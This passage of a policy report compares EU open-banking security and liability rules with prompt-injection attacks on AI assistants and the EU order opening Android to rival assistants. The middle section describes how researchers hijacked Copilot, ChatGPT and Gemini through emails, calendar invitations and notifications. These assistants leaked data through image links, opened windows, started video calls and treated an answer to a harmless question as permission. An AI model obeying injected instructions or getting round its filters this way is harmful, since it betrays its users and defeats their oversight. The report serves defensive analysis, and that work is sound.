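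The accessibility permission also weakens every other consent screen on the phone, because software that has it can press "Allow" itself. Xu and colleagues describe ransomware that locks a phone and demands payment. Once the victim grants the accessibility permission, the ransomware opens Android's request for administrator rights and confirms it without the user. A hijacked AI assistant with the same power over the screen could also approve requests. Asking the user to confirm a payment therefore helps only if the assistant cannot press the confirmation button.

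## Open banking in Europe: required access with licences and liability

European banks must let outside firms read a customer's accounts and start payments from them if the customer agrees. A firm with this access can do much of what a banking trojan does with Android's accessibility interface. Android was designed to let any app ask for that interface, but European law restricts account access to licensed firms. It also requires those firms to identify themselves and specifies who refunds the customer if someone takes money without permission.

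The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), usually called the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), covers two kinds of service. An account information service collects a customer's balances and transactions, often from several banks, and shows them in one place. A payment initiation service starts a transfer from the customer's account, for instance to pay an online shop without a card. Anyone with an online payment account has the right to use both, and the bank must cooperate even if it has no contract with the firm providing the service. Banks and regulators call this open banking.

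### The shared passwords that came before

Both services are older than PSD2. Firms typically asked customers for their online banking username and password, then logged in as the customer. The EU's previous payments directive, from 2007, did not cover payment initiation, so companies could offer it without supervision.

Sharing a password is close to the opposite of least privilege. A budgeting app that needed to see one current account could also see the customer's savings and might be able to move them. The bank could not tell whether the customer, the app or a thief was using the password. If it became suspicious, it could only block the login for everyone, including the customer.

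The EU could have banned the practice, but the European Parliament and Council wanted existing firms to carry on under clear rules, partly because their services were cheap for shops and let people without cards buy things online. Many customers were already giving access away in a form that nobody controlled, so PSD2 was partly a security measure. For the same reason, the engineers' argument that required access weakens a system is less convincing here.

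A customer's login details may still pass through a licensed firm, provided it sends them securely and keeps them from everyone else. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, sets the technical standards and requires that the firm's staff never be able to read the login details. The main change is that the firm must identify itself to the bank whenever it connects.

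### Licences, certificates and the right to refuse

A firm needs authorisation from a national supervisor to offer either service. Because these firms do not hold customers' money, lawmakers thought it disproportionate to make them maintain the capital reserves required of other payment companies. The firms must instead carry professional insurance or a similar guarantee to cover any losses they cause.

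The law also limits what a licensed firm may do. A payment firm may ask only for the data it needs to make the payment and may not change the amount or the payee. An account information firm may look only at the accounts the customer has chosen and may use the data only for the service the customer requested. These rules make least privilege a legal requirement, but much of their effect depends on the firm's honesty and the supervisor's attention, because a bank can refuse to show an account the customer did not choose but cannot see how the firm uses the data afterwards.

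A licence from one EU country lets a firm operate in the others, so a Spanish customer may depend on a Lithuanian supervisor. In an emergency such as large-scale fraud, authorities in the customer's country can take temporary measures themselves. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the national supervisors, keeps a central public register of licensed firms.

The firm proves its identity to the bank with a digital certificate that carries its authorisation number, the name of its supervisor and its permitted roles. The bank's computer can therefore reject a payment order from a firm licensed only to read accounts. But the certificate cannot show that the firm is behaving properly. Criminals who took control of a licensed firm's certificate would look like that firm to the bank. A certificate might also remain valid after the firm loses its licence, so the bank has reason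 to check the register as well.

A bank may block a firm only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access by that firm. It must tell the customer, report the case to its supervisor immediately and restore access once the reason for the block is gone. The bank also may not obstruct the firm in other ways, such as requiring an extra registration or asking customers to confirm again that they agreed to the firm's service.

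These limits exist because banks compete with the firms they must admit and could use security as an excuse to keep them out. The limits also mean that a bank with a well-founded suspicion but little evidence may have to leave the connection open. The bank still checks the customer's identity, and for payments this check matters more than the firm's certificate.

### A €50 payment

That check is called strong customer authentication. The customer has to provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a registered phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. This produces an authentication code that the bank accepts only once. The customer may never see the code, because a banking app can send it in the background.

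Suppose a customer buys shoes for €50 from an online shop and chooses to pay through a payment initiation firm. The firm connects to her bank, presents its certificate and asks for a €50 transfer to the shop. The bank shows her the amount and the payee. She approves with her phone and fingerprint, and the bank receives a code that is valid only for a €50 payment to that shop.

If an intruder at the payment firm changes €50 to €500, or replaces the shop with another payee, the code becomes invalid. The code also works only once. To take more money, the intruder needs the customer to approve another payment, and her bank has to show her the new amount and payee first. The UK has kept the same rule since leaving the EU, in *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, the standards of its financial regulator, the FCA.

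Banks can skip this approval for some online payments of up to €30, though the shoes cost more than that. They can also skip it if the customer has listed the shop as a trusted payee, or if the bank's monitoring rates the payment as low-risk and the bank's overall fraud rate is low enough. For transfers of up to €100, fraud may not exceed 0.015% of the value of the bank's online transfers. For transfers of up to €500, the limit is 0.005%.

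Without the exemptions, customers would have to approve every small purchase, and might learn to approve without looking. The exemptions also shift risk away from customers. If the bank did not require strong authentication for a payment that turns out to be unauthorised, the customer loses nothing unless she acted fraudulently.

Reading an account requires much less approval. Once the customer has authenticated, an account information firm can usually fetch her balance and the last 90 days of transactions for up to 180 days before she must authenticate again. It can do this up to four times a day when she is not using the service, or more often if she and the bank agree. An intruder who took over such a firm could therefore read many people's recent transactions without their approval, but could not empty their accounts as easily.

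### What the code cannot stop

The code protects the payment the customer approved, even if she approved the wrong one. If the shoe shop is fake, the code still works as designed, and the €50 goes to the criminal who runs the shop.

A more expensive version begins with a phone call from someone who claims to be from the customer's bank. The caller warns that thieves are about to empty her account and tells her to move €5,000 to a "safe" one. Her app shows the true amount and payee, but the caller has already given her an explanation for both, so she loses the money even though every technical control works. Criminals talk Android users into granting the accessibility permission in much the same way.

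Under PSD2, a transfer also counts as correct if the bank sends it to the account number on the order, even if the account belongs to someone other than the payee the customer named. A criminal could send a fake invoice in a builder's name with the criminal's own account number, and the customer's approval would apply to that account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name with the account number before sending a euro transfer, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). This should catch many false invoices, but it will not help a customer who believes a caller's reason for sending money to a stranger.

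### Who refunds the customer

If money leaves an account without the customer's consent, the bank must refund it by the end of the next business day. It can delay only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the authorities. If the payment went through an outside firm, the bank still refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. The firm has to prove that its part of the payment worked properly.

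Under this rule, customers do not have to work out whether the bank, the payment firm or their own phone failed, which would be very hard for them. The rule also gives firms a financial reason to protect their systems. Their insurers may ask about security before agreeing to cover them.

Customers may have to pay up to €50 of the loss when a card or other means of payment is lost, stolen or misused. They bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent, for instance with their login details. The bank has to provide evidence of the fraud or gross negligence, and a record that someone used the correct login details may not be enough.

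Liability works well for payments because a bank can refund the money, but it cannot undo the disclosure of someone's transactions, which may reveal an illness, a political donation or an affair. PSD2 provides no automatic compensation for stolen account data, so a victim would presumably have to seek it under general data protection law. Reading account data also requires fewer approval checks than making a payment, and the remedy for misuse is weaker.

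The refund also depends on the payment being unauthorised. Under PSD2, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it, and a customer who approves a transfer because of a lie has usually consented in this sense. A bank normally has to repay a customer whose login details were stolen, unless she was grossly negligent, but she bears the loss if a thief persuades her to send the money herself. The bank therefore has less financial reason to prevent that kind of fraud.

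### Fraud figures

The EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) jointly reported in December 2025 that payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all transactions. They found that strong authentication still worked against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop, particularly with cards, but that criminals were increasingly manipulating customers into making payments.

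Fraudulent credit transfers, in which the payer's bank sends money directly to another account, totalled €2.5 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. That was 24% more than in 2023. Card fraud rose by 4%, to €1.3 billion.

Payment companies based in Ireland recorded €112.7 million in fraud losses in 2025, and their customers bore €84 million, about three-quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). This is roughly what one would expect under the liability rules if deception is replacing the theft of login details.

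These headline figures count open banking transfers as credit transfers, without separating payments started by outside firms from those that customers start in their bank's own app. They therefore show that deception is a serious problem for bank payments in general, but not whether open banking makes it better or worse. Judging that would require comparing the fraud rate for payments through outside firms with the rate for similar payments made directly. Fraud statistics also count stolen money, so they would not include cases where an intruder only copied account data.

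Open banking has not had a public scandal comparable to Athens or Salt Typhoon, but this is only weak evidence that the access is secure. PSD2 as passed in 2015 required firms to report major security incidents to their supervisor, which passed the details to the EBA and the ECB. Firms also had to warn customers whose money might be affected. The directive did not require anyone to publish the reports, so outsiders may never have heard of some failures.

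### The rules that will replace PSD2

The EU has almost finished replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025 (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member states' governments adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so autumn 2028 at the earliest.

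Under the current standards, a bank can build a separate interface for outside firms or admit them through the login page its customers use. Even with a separate interface, the bank may have to let firms use the customer page when the interface breaks down. The standards allow firms to presume a breakdown after five requests in a row get no reply within 30 seconds. This fallback stops a bank from shutting out competitors with an unreliable interface, but it brings back part of the old practice, since a firm using the customer page may see more than it needs.

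According to the technology vendor Binar, the new regulation will make the separate interface the standard means of access and ban access through the customer page. That should make it easier for banks to limit what each firm can see. It will also make the firms more dependent on the quality of the banks' interfaces.

The Portugal Brief reports that the regulation will also require phone makers and mobile operators to give payment apps, on fair terms, the hardware and software access they need, including access to the contactless payment chip. Lídia Pereira, who negotiated the law for the centre-right group in Parliament, argued that how people can pay should not depend on the brand of their phone.

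Other changes deal with deception. The check of the payee's name will extend to all credit transfers, but only 27 months after the regulation enters into force. Banks will have to monitor transactions more closely, and Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* notes that failing to do so can affect who gets a refund. Customers will be able to set spending limits that the bank is not allowed to change on its own.

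If a customer raises a limit through an app or by phone, the higher limit will by default take effect only after four hours. The customer can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change is also delayed. A caller who persuades someone to remove the protection therefore cannot benefit immediately, and the victim has time to become suspicious or speak to a relative. The delay will give less protection to people who always keep a high limit.

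The regulation will also make banks refund customers in full when a criminal posing as their bank tricks them into paying. The customer must notify the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal in writing, and it can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. This gives banks a stronger reason to detect such payments, although they will also pay for some frauds they could hardly have noticed.

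The refund does not cover a criminal who poses as a police officer, a courier or a relative. Parliament had tried to include impersonation of other organisations, such as the police and tax authorities, according to Binar, but the final text left it out. The limit makes some sense because a bank has more control over the use of its own name than over a stranger's claim to be a police officer. But customers may find a fake police officer as convincing as a fake bank employee, and criminals can switch to a story that the refund does not cover.

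## AI assistants hijacked through the text they read

Prompt injection lets an outsider exploit the access an AI assistant already has, whereas an attacker using a banking trojan must first persuade the victim to grant access. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used this technique to take control of Microsoft's and Google's assistants with an email, a calendar invitation or a chat message.

The researchers carried out these attacks in controlled tests and told the companies before publishing, and there is no evidence that criminals used the same flaws. Real breaches do seem to happen, because *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that IBM puts their average cost at $5.89 million.

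### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the company emails and files that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could make Copilot leak this material by sending the employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. Nothing happened until the employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot then searched for relevant material and passed the email to the language model along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee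 did not have to click on anything and at most saw what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft had prepared for attacks like this. One filter screened for injected instructions, another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a third control stopped the software from loading images from unapproved sites. The researchers bypassed all three, the last by going through a Microsoft service that the control allowed.

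Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The researchers published the following month.

Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the attackers could not use the most obvious action right. They needed only its context rights and an answer that the employee's software would display. Making an assistant read-only therefore does not keep what it reads private unless the surrounding software also controls every route by which data can leave.

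Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer, so Reddy and Gujral overstate it when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection "being weaponized" to steal data from an AI product in general use. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes a similar flaw that researchers had found in the same product in February 2024. An email made Copilot collect private material from the inbox and hide it in a link, but the user had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later the Aim researchers had an attack that needed no click.

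Other companies' products had the same problem. ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions could make the feature search the inbox and send what it found to an outside website. OpenAI's servers sent the data, so an employer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

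### Gemini and the calendar invitation

Google's assistant Gemini had access to the user's email, calendar and files. It could also operate lights, boilers and motorised windows through Google Home, and on Android it could open web pages and other apps.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini on the web and on phones, and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. In most of their tests, they sent the user a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title and treated the instructions as ones to follow.

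Google had divided Gemini into parts partly to prevent this. A main model plans the work and hands tasks to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home. The calendar agent cannot start the home agent and can only report back to the main model. But its report included the invitation's title, so the attacker's instructions reached the main model, the only part of Gemini that could start every other agent. Google's safeguards stopped Gemini from starting an unrelated agent straight away, so the researchers instructed it to wait for the user's next ordinary reply.

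The researchers describe 14 scenarios. Gemini read out abuse, promoted an investment, deleted an appointment, turned on a boiler and opened the windows of a flat. It also started a Zoom call that showed the user on video, revealed roughly where the user was, and sent the titles of meetings and the subject line of an email to an outside server. At least two were not new experiments. One relied on someone else's earlier demonstration that an attacker could plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory. Another was a worm that would email itself to the victim's contacts, which they presented as something an attacker could build.

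The attacks that reached other apps worked only on Android, where the operating system let Gemini open those apps. An attacker who hijacked a conversation with Gemini could use this system-level access to control the phone's camera.

The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high or critical risks. The ratings reflect how much harm an attack could do and how easy it would be, not how often attacks succeed. The researchers considered the attacks easy because an attacker needed only a laptop and the victim's email address. Users can set their calendars to reject invitations from strangers, which would block some attacks but not those from a colleague or a former partner.

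Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, handling web links more strictly and adding filters to detect injected instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the live product.

The researchers also estimated that a set of five defences would make the attacks unlikely, because an attacker would then need advanced knowledge of AI, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. One of the researchers soon tested a similar prediction.

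### Notifications and the user's "yes"

Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach returned to Gemini after Google had strengthened it, and published the results in *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026). This time he used phone notifications, which Gemini on Android can read aloud and answer. Anyone who can make a notification appear, for example by sending a text or WhatsApp message, can give the assistant text to read.

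Yair first made Gemini announce messages that the user's contacts had never written. The attacker did not need to know any contact's name, because Gemini could take one from the user's other notifications. A driver who hears that their boss has asked for a document has little reason to doubt it. Gemini took no action on the phone in this attack, so a rule requiring confirmation of sensitive actions would not have applied.

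Making Gemini act was harder, because Google's new safeguards stopped it from holding an instruction until the user's next reply, and Yair's old method failed every time. He found by trial and error that Gemini would still carry out a sensitive action if it had just asked for permission and the user had said yes. He then made it ask for permission in a form the user was unlikely to notice or understand, together with a harmless question. When the user answered the harmless question, Gemini treated the answer as permission.

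With this method, he could again open windows and start a video call. He also got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to schedule a task to read out recent messages every evening, both of which the team had failed to do the first time. The memory belongs to the user's Google account, so an attack on a phone could affect what Gemini does on the same person's computer or smart speaker.

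SafeBreach reported the flaws on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google supplied its statement about the calendar study. In November Google confirmed that improvements to its content filter had stopped the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported no sign that anyone else had used them.

The earlier estimate of months of work and a cluster of processors now looks too high. Yair's result isn't a clean test of that estimate, because he knew Gemini unusually well and Google may not have adopted all five defences. But he found the gap by trying different messages and watching how Gemini responded, which an attacker could also do on their own account.

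### Why the weakness persists

Older software had a similar problem. A carelessly built website might insert a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database treats the text as a value to store or look up, whatever it contains.

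Language models have no equivalent, because the company's rules, the user's question and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers can train the model to give more weight to the user, but this only makes attacks less likely to succeed. Reddy and Gujral note that ordinary language is too flexible for the strict format checks that protect databases. SafeBreach compares the model to a single "magic box" that takes in instructions from every side, so an attacker only has to look legitimate enough.

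Hijacking is hard to prevent partly because people want an assistant to act on what others write, such as by putting a dentist's new appointment time in the calendar or paying the amount on an invoice. A model that ignored every request in an email would be safe but not very useful. An assistant therefore has to distinguish reasonable requests from hostile ones, which sometimes differ only in the sender's intention.

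Researchers keep finding new examples. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome.

### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates vary widely with the model, the task and the number of attempts. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares 22 recent models working as agents on office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The testers hid attacks in the task material and gave each attack five tries.

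Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attacks succeeding in 2.4% of cases, compared with 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. The average across the 21 models in the original test was 34.9%. PromptArmor sells AI security and benefits if customers worry, but its figures for the best models are not far from what some developers report themselves. According to Cross, OpenAI said in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which are hidden in outside material, and 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions.

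Prompt injection results for Anthropic's Claude Opus models depend heavily on the test. The results below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, VentureBeat and PromptArmor. Gray Swan is a security firm that tests models for several developers.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
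|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen, after 1 and 200 attempts, without added safeguards | 17.8% and 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, after 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
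| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | PromptArmor's office tasks, 5 attempts | 10.0% | PromptArmor |

Only the browsing test results are consistent with the suggestion that Opus 5 "may have solved" the problem. Even on that test, a model that failed 2% of the time would have about a one in 14 chance of a perfect score, if the 129 scenarios were independent. PromptArmor's attackers did much better against the same model with different tasks and newer attacks.

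The models are nonetheless improving. On the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In PromptArmor's ranking, the rate for xAI's models fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. Newer models are not always safer, though. Attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, succeeded in 50.0% of cases, compared with 31.4% for Kimi K3.

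The results for operating a screen are the most relevant to a phone assistant that can take actions, and Opus 4.6 resisted attacks far less well there than in coding. They also show why a low success rate for a single attempt is only limited reassurance. An attacker can send a second email if the first one fails, and can send the same email to many people. If an attack worked on 1% of assistants and a million of them read it, the attacker would control 10,000.

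### What the defences achieve

Filters and similar safeguards can greatly reduce the success rate of prompt injection. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes tests in which an adaptive automated attacker had 100 attempts in each setting. Against Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards lowered that to 7.6%, and its improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. Even so, the company wrote that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem". According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved.

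Filters have to recognise an attack, and attackers can keep rewording it. Microsoft's filter missed EchoLeak because the email read like a normal request to a colleague. Google's improved filter stopped Yair's notification attacks but did not change how Gemini takes in instructions.

A more ambitious defense is to separate trusted from untrusted text. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should mark everything from outside the company and tell the model never to obey it, but they did not measure how well this works. The defense depends on the model following that instruction while it reads the marked text, so an attacker could still mislead it.

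A firmer approach enforces the limit in ordinary program code, which the text a model reads cannot override. Nassi and colleagues propose that once an assistant has read outside material, it should need the user's agreement to start other agents or save anything to memory. This could have stopped the calendar attacks whatever the invitation said. It would also interrupt many useful tasks. Even adding a flight from an airline's email to the calendar would need the user's agreement.

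The researchers also suggest having the assistant work through a request both with and without the outside material, and checking with the user when the results differ. That should expose an invitation that makes the assistant open a window. The comparison helps less when the user wants the assistant to act on an email, because the results will then differ whether or not the email is hostile.

Asking users before consequential actions gives them a chance to stop an attack, but Yair's work shows how this can fail. Gemini both asked the question and interpreted the answer, and the attacker controlled what Gemini said. A confirmation would be more reliable if the operating system displayed the exact action on a separate screen and accepted only a tap that the assistant could not make itself. European banks do something similar when they tie a customer's approval to one amount and one payee.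 Confirming actions this way would interrupt users more often.

Confirmation also does little against a leak like EchoLeak, because the employee had only asked a question and there was no consequential action to approve. To stop that leak, Microsoft had to close the route the data took out. Users can reduce the risk by switching off connections they don't need, which is a manual form of least privilege. Nassi and colleagues don't think users should have to manage this risk themselves, because most are not security experts and may not understand what they have allowed.

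### No law had required these connections

Microsoft and Google connected their assistants to email, calendars and homes because it made their products more attractive. No law required them to do so or to give a competitor access. OpenAI likewise chose to offer its users a connection to Gmail. These cases are evidence about AI assistants but not about legal mandates, so EchoLeak is not an example of required access that went wrong.

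These attacks also weaken any argument that access is safe as long as only a system's maker has it. Google cites the risk of prompt injection in its case against the EU's order, but it controlled both Gemini and Android when a calendar invitation could start a video call.

A mandate can still affect how far the damage spreads and who can repair it. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for every customer at once because it ran Copilot, the email service and the software that displayed the answers. If a competitor's assistant on an Android phone had the same flaw, Google could restrict the interfaces the assistant used, where the law allowed, but could not retrain the competitor's model or correct its filters.

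Opening the hooks to more companies would also let in assistants of very different quality, and one built on the weakest model in PromptArmor's ranking could be much easier to hijack than Gemini. But the company that makes an assistant is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. Google's two Gemini 4 models lead the ranking, while its Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 22.4%, ranks behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

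## The European order to open Android to rival AI assistants

Microsoft and Google chose to give their assistants the access that researchers turned against users in 2025 and 2026. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Markets Act, ordered Google to give other companies' assistants much the same access on Android phones. Most of the changes are due by August 2027.

The order has more safeguards than the Commission first proposed. Google considers them too weak, while a legal critic thinks they give Google too much control over its competitors. Much depends on the rules for certifying rival assistants. Google must write these rules and does not have to publish even a draft until February 2027.

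### What Article 6(7) requires

The DMA imposes duties on gatekeepers, companies whose platforms are an important route between businesses and their customers. The Commission listed Android as such a platform in September 2023, and Google has had to comply since March 2024. Under Article 6(7), Google must let other developers use the hardware and software features that Android controls, free of charge and as effectively as Google's own services do. If Gemini can operate other apps, rival assistants must be able to do so too.

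Under the article, a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to keep this access from compromising the integrity of the operating system, but must justify them. The clause does not mention security or privacy, an omission that matters in the dispute over certification.

Article 6(7) does not list particular features, but the Commission can use specification proceedings, which last at most six months, to spell out what a gatekeeper must do. It opened proceedings on Android and AI services in January 2026 and asked for comments on a draft in its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*. It issued the final decision, in case DMA.100220, in July. The decision is binding, but the procedure does not assess whether Google has broken the law and cannot lead to a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance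 to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission would need a separate investigation to fine Google for ignoring the order.

The Commission acted because about 60% of European mobile users have Android phones, and Google gives Gemini access that it denies to assistants that users install themselves. A user can download ChatGPT but cannot wake it by voice while the screen is off or have it operate a shopping app. Google replies that phone manufacturers can already build other companies' assistants deeply into their devices after vetting them. This helps only AI companies that can reach a deal with a manufacturer.

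### The eleven features

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers about the decision, lists 11 features in four groups. Five of the features are restricted, and Google may require an assistant to obtain a certificate before using them.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open on top of another app and use what is on the screen | No |
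| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own wake word, even with the display off | No |
| Context | Centralised access to apps' data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Follow what the user is doing and make suggestions unasked | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
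| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate other apps as a user would | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings, such as Bluetooth or screen brightness | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use AI models already on the phone, including Google's Gemini Nano | No |
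| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

The resource features mainly concern fair competition and may help privacy. A small company that can run a model on the phone has less need to send the user's messages to its own servers. Invocation carries some risk, because a phone that waits for a wake word must keep its microphone on. Apple (2026), which has its own reasons to oppose the order, warned in its response to the draft that voice activation could lead to accidental or unauthorised recording.

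The security dispute is mostly about the context and action groups. An assistant can act in other apps in two main ways, which differ in who decides what it may do. With structured integration, an app's developer chooses which tasks to offer, and the user chooses whether to let assistants request them. Google has to offer tasks in Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone.

With screen automation, the assistant reads an app's screen and presses its buttons. Software can do something similar through Android's accessibility interface, but here the assistant works in a separate virtual window, so the user can do something else in the meantime and may not notice a mistake or an attack. The Commission's description requires the user's consent but does not mention the app developer's.

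Whenever Google adds a function to any of these features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time. The order also covers Android phones from other manufacturers, and Google may not reserve access for the user's default assistant.

### Ordering a meal

One of the Commission's examples is an assistant that orders food from a restaurant. It opens the delivery app, selects the dish (perhaps when told only "as usual") and adds the delivery details. The Commission does not say which feature handles each step, but its descriptions show roughly how the order would work.

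Suppose a woman driving home says her assistant's wake word and asks for her usual from a Thai restaurant. Hotword detection lets the assistant respond while the phone's screen is off. A speech recognition model, on the phone or on the company's servers, turns her words into text. To find her usual order, the assistant can search app data on the phone, if the delivery app stores past orders there and both she and the app's developer have agreed to share them.

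If the delivery app offers ordering as a task, the assistant passes it the dish and the address through structured integration. Otherwise, it uses screen automation to open the app in a virtual window, find the dish and press the buttons for the user. Background execution lets it finish while she follows a map on the screen.

The assistant could interpret her spoken request without a certificate, but it would need one to use the features that search her app data and place the order. While using them, it might read text written by strangers, such as menu descriptions or customer reviews. An attacker could hide an instruction in a review, as researchers did in calendar invitations.

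The harm that instruction could do depends on what else the assistant can reach. The assistant doesn't need the woman's emails or banking app to order dinner. Under least privilege, the phone would confine it to the delivery app until it had placed the order. The Commission instead describes consent by feature, where users decide, for example, which assistants may use screen automation. That is better than a single permission for everything, but someone who switches on screen automation to order dinner may also be switching it on for other apps.

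### Consent and certification

Users will be able to give or refuse explicit consent for each feature. The order also forbids Google to add unnecessary friction for rivals and requires their access to be as effective as Google's own. Google would therefore find it hard to defend showing an alarming warning for ChatGPT but not for Gemini. These rules protect competitors from scare tactics, but they also give Google a commercial reason to keep warnings mild, because it might have to show any stronger warning for Gemini too.

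Banking trojans obtained Android's accessibility permission even though users had to consent, because users could not tell what an app's maker intended. Certification partly addresses this problem by having someone examine the assistant before Android offers it to the user. The certification conditions must be objective and treat companies alike, and Google may not add commercial requirements.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the measures, quotes some of the conditions that Google may set. An assistant may have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer may have to keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for checking how well the assistant resists them. The assistant may also need "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on what the user wants. That condition could exclude both a trojan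 with a crude chat window and a legitimate assistant that does a few simple things well.

Certification should work best against dishonest developers. It is harder to certify that an honest developer's assistant will resist prompt injection, because results vary so much between tests and between model versions. A developer could get an assistant certified with one model and switch to a less resistant one a few months later, unless the terms require new tests after each major change.

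The measures also let Google temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google needs "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has been engaging in practices that can cause serious and immediate harm to users. European banks face a similar rule when they want to block a payment firm. The wording clearly covers an assistant whose maker steals data, but it may not cover one from an honest maker if a researcher has found a flaw like EchoLeak that nobody has exploited yet. Google would presumably want to suspend that assistant before criminals used the flaw, and the certification terms could settle whether it may.

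The Commission set these deadlines:

- By 1 February 2027, Google publishes draft terms for certification, on which the Commission and other companies can comment.
- By 1 May 2027, it publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks.
- By 1 August 2027, the features work for rivals in Android 18, the next major version.
- By 1 August 2028, in Android 19, several assistants can listen for their own wake words at the same time.

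A developer who applies on the first day could have an answer by the end of May 2027, two months before the main deadline. The assessors can run many automated attacks against an assistant in four weeks, but they will have had little practice.

### Ambient data without a certificate

Google set out its objections in August 2026. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android's security at Google, welcomed the certification of some features but called it "alarming" that others, including ambient data, had no such protection. They wrote that Google would have to give any unvetted app "continuous, hidden background access" to microphones and screens, which is what malware makers want.

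The Commission's list supports them on the main point. Ambient data is not a restricted feature, so an assistant will not need a certificate to receive a live feed from the microphone, camera or screen.

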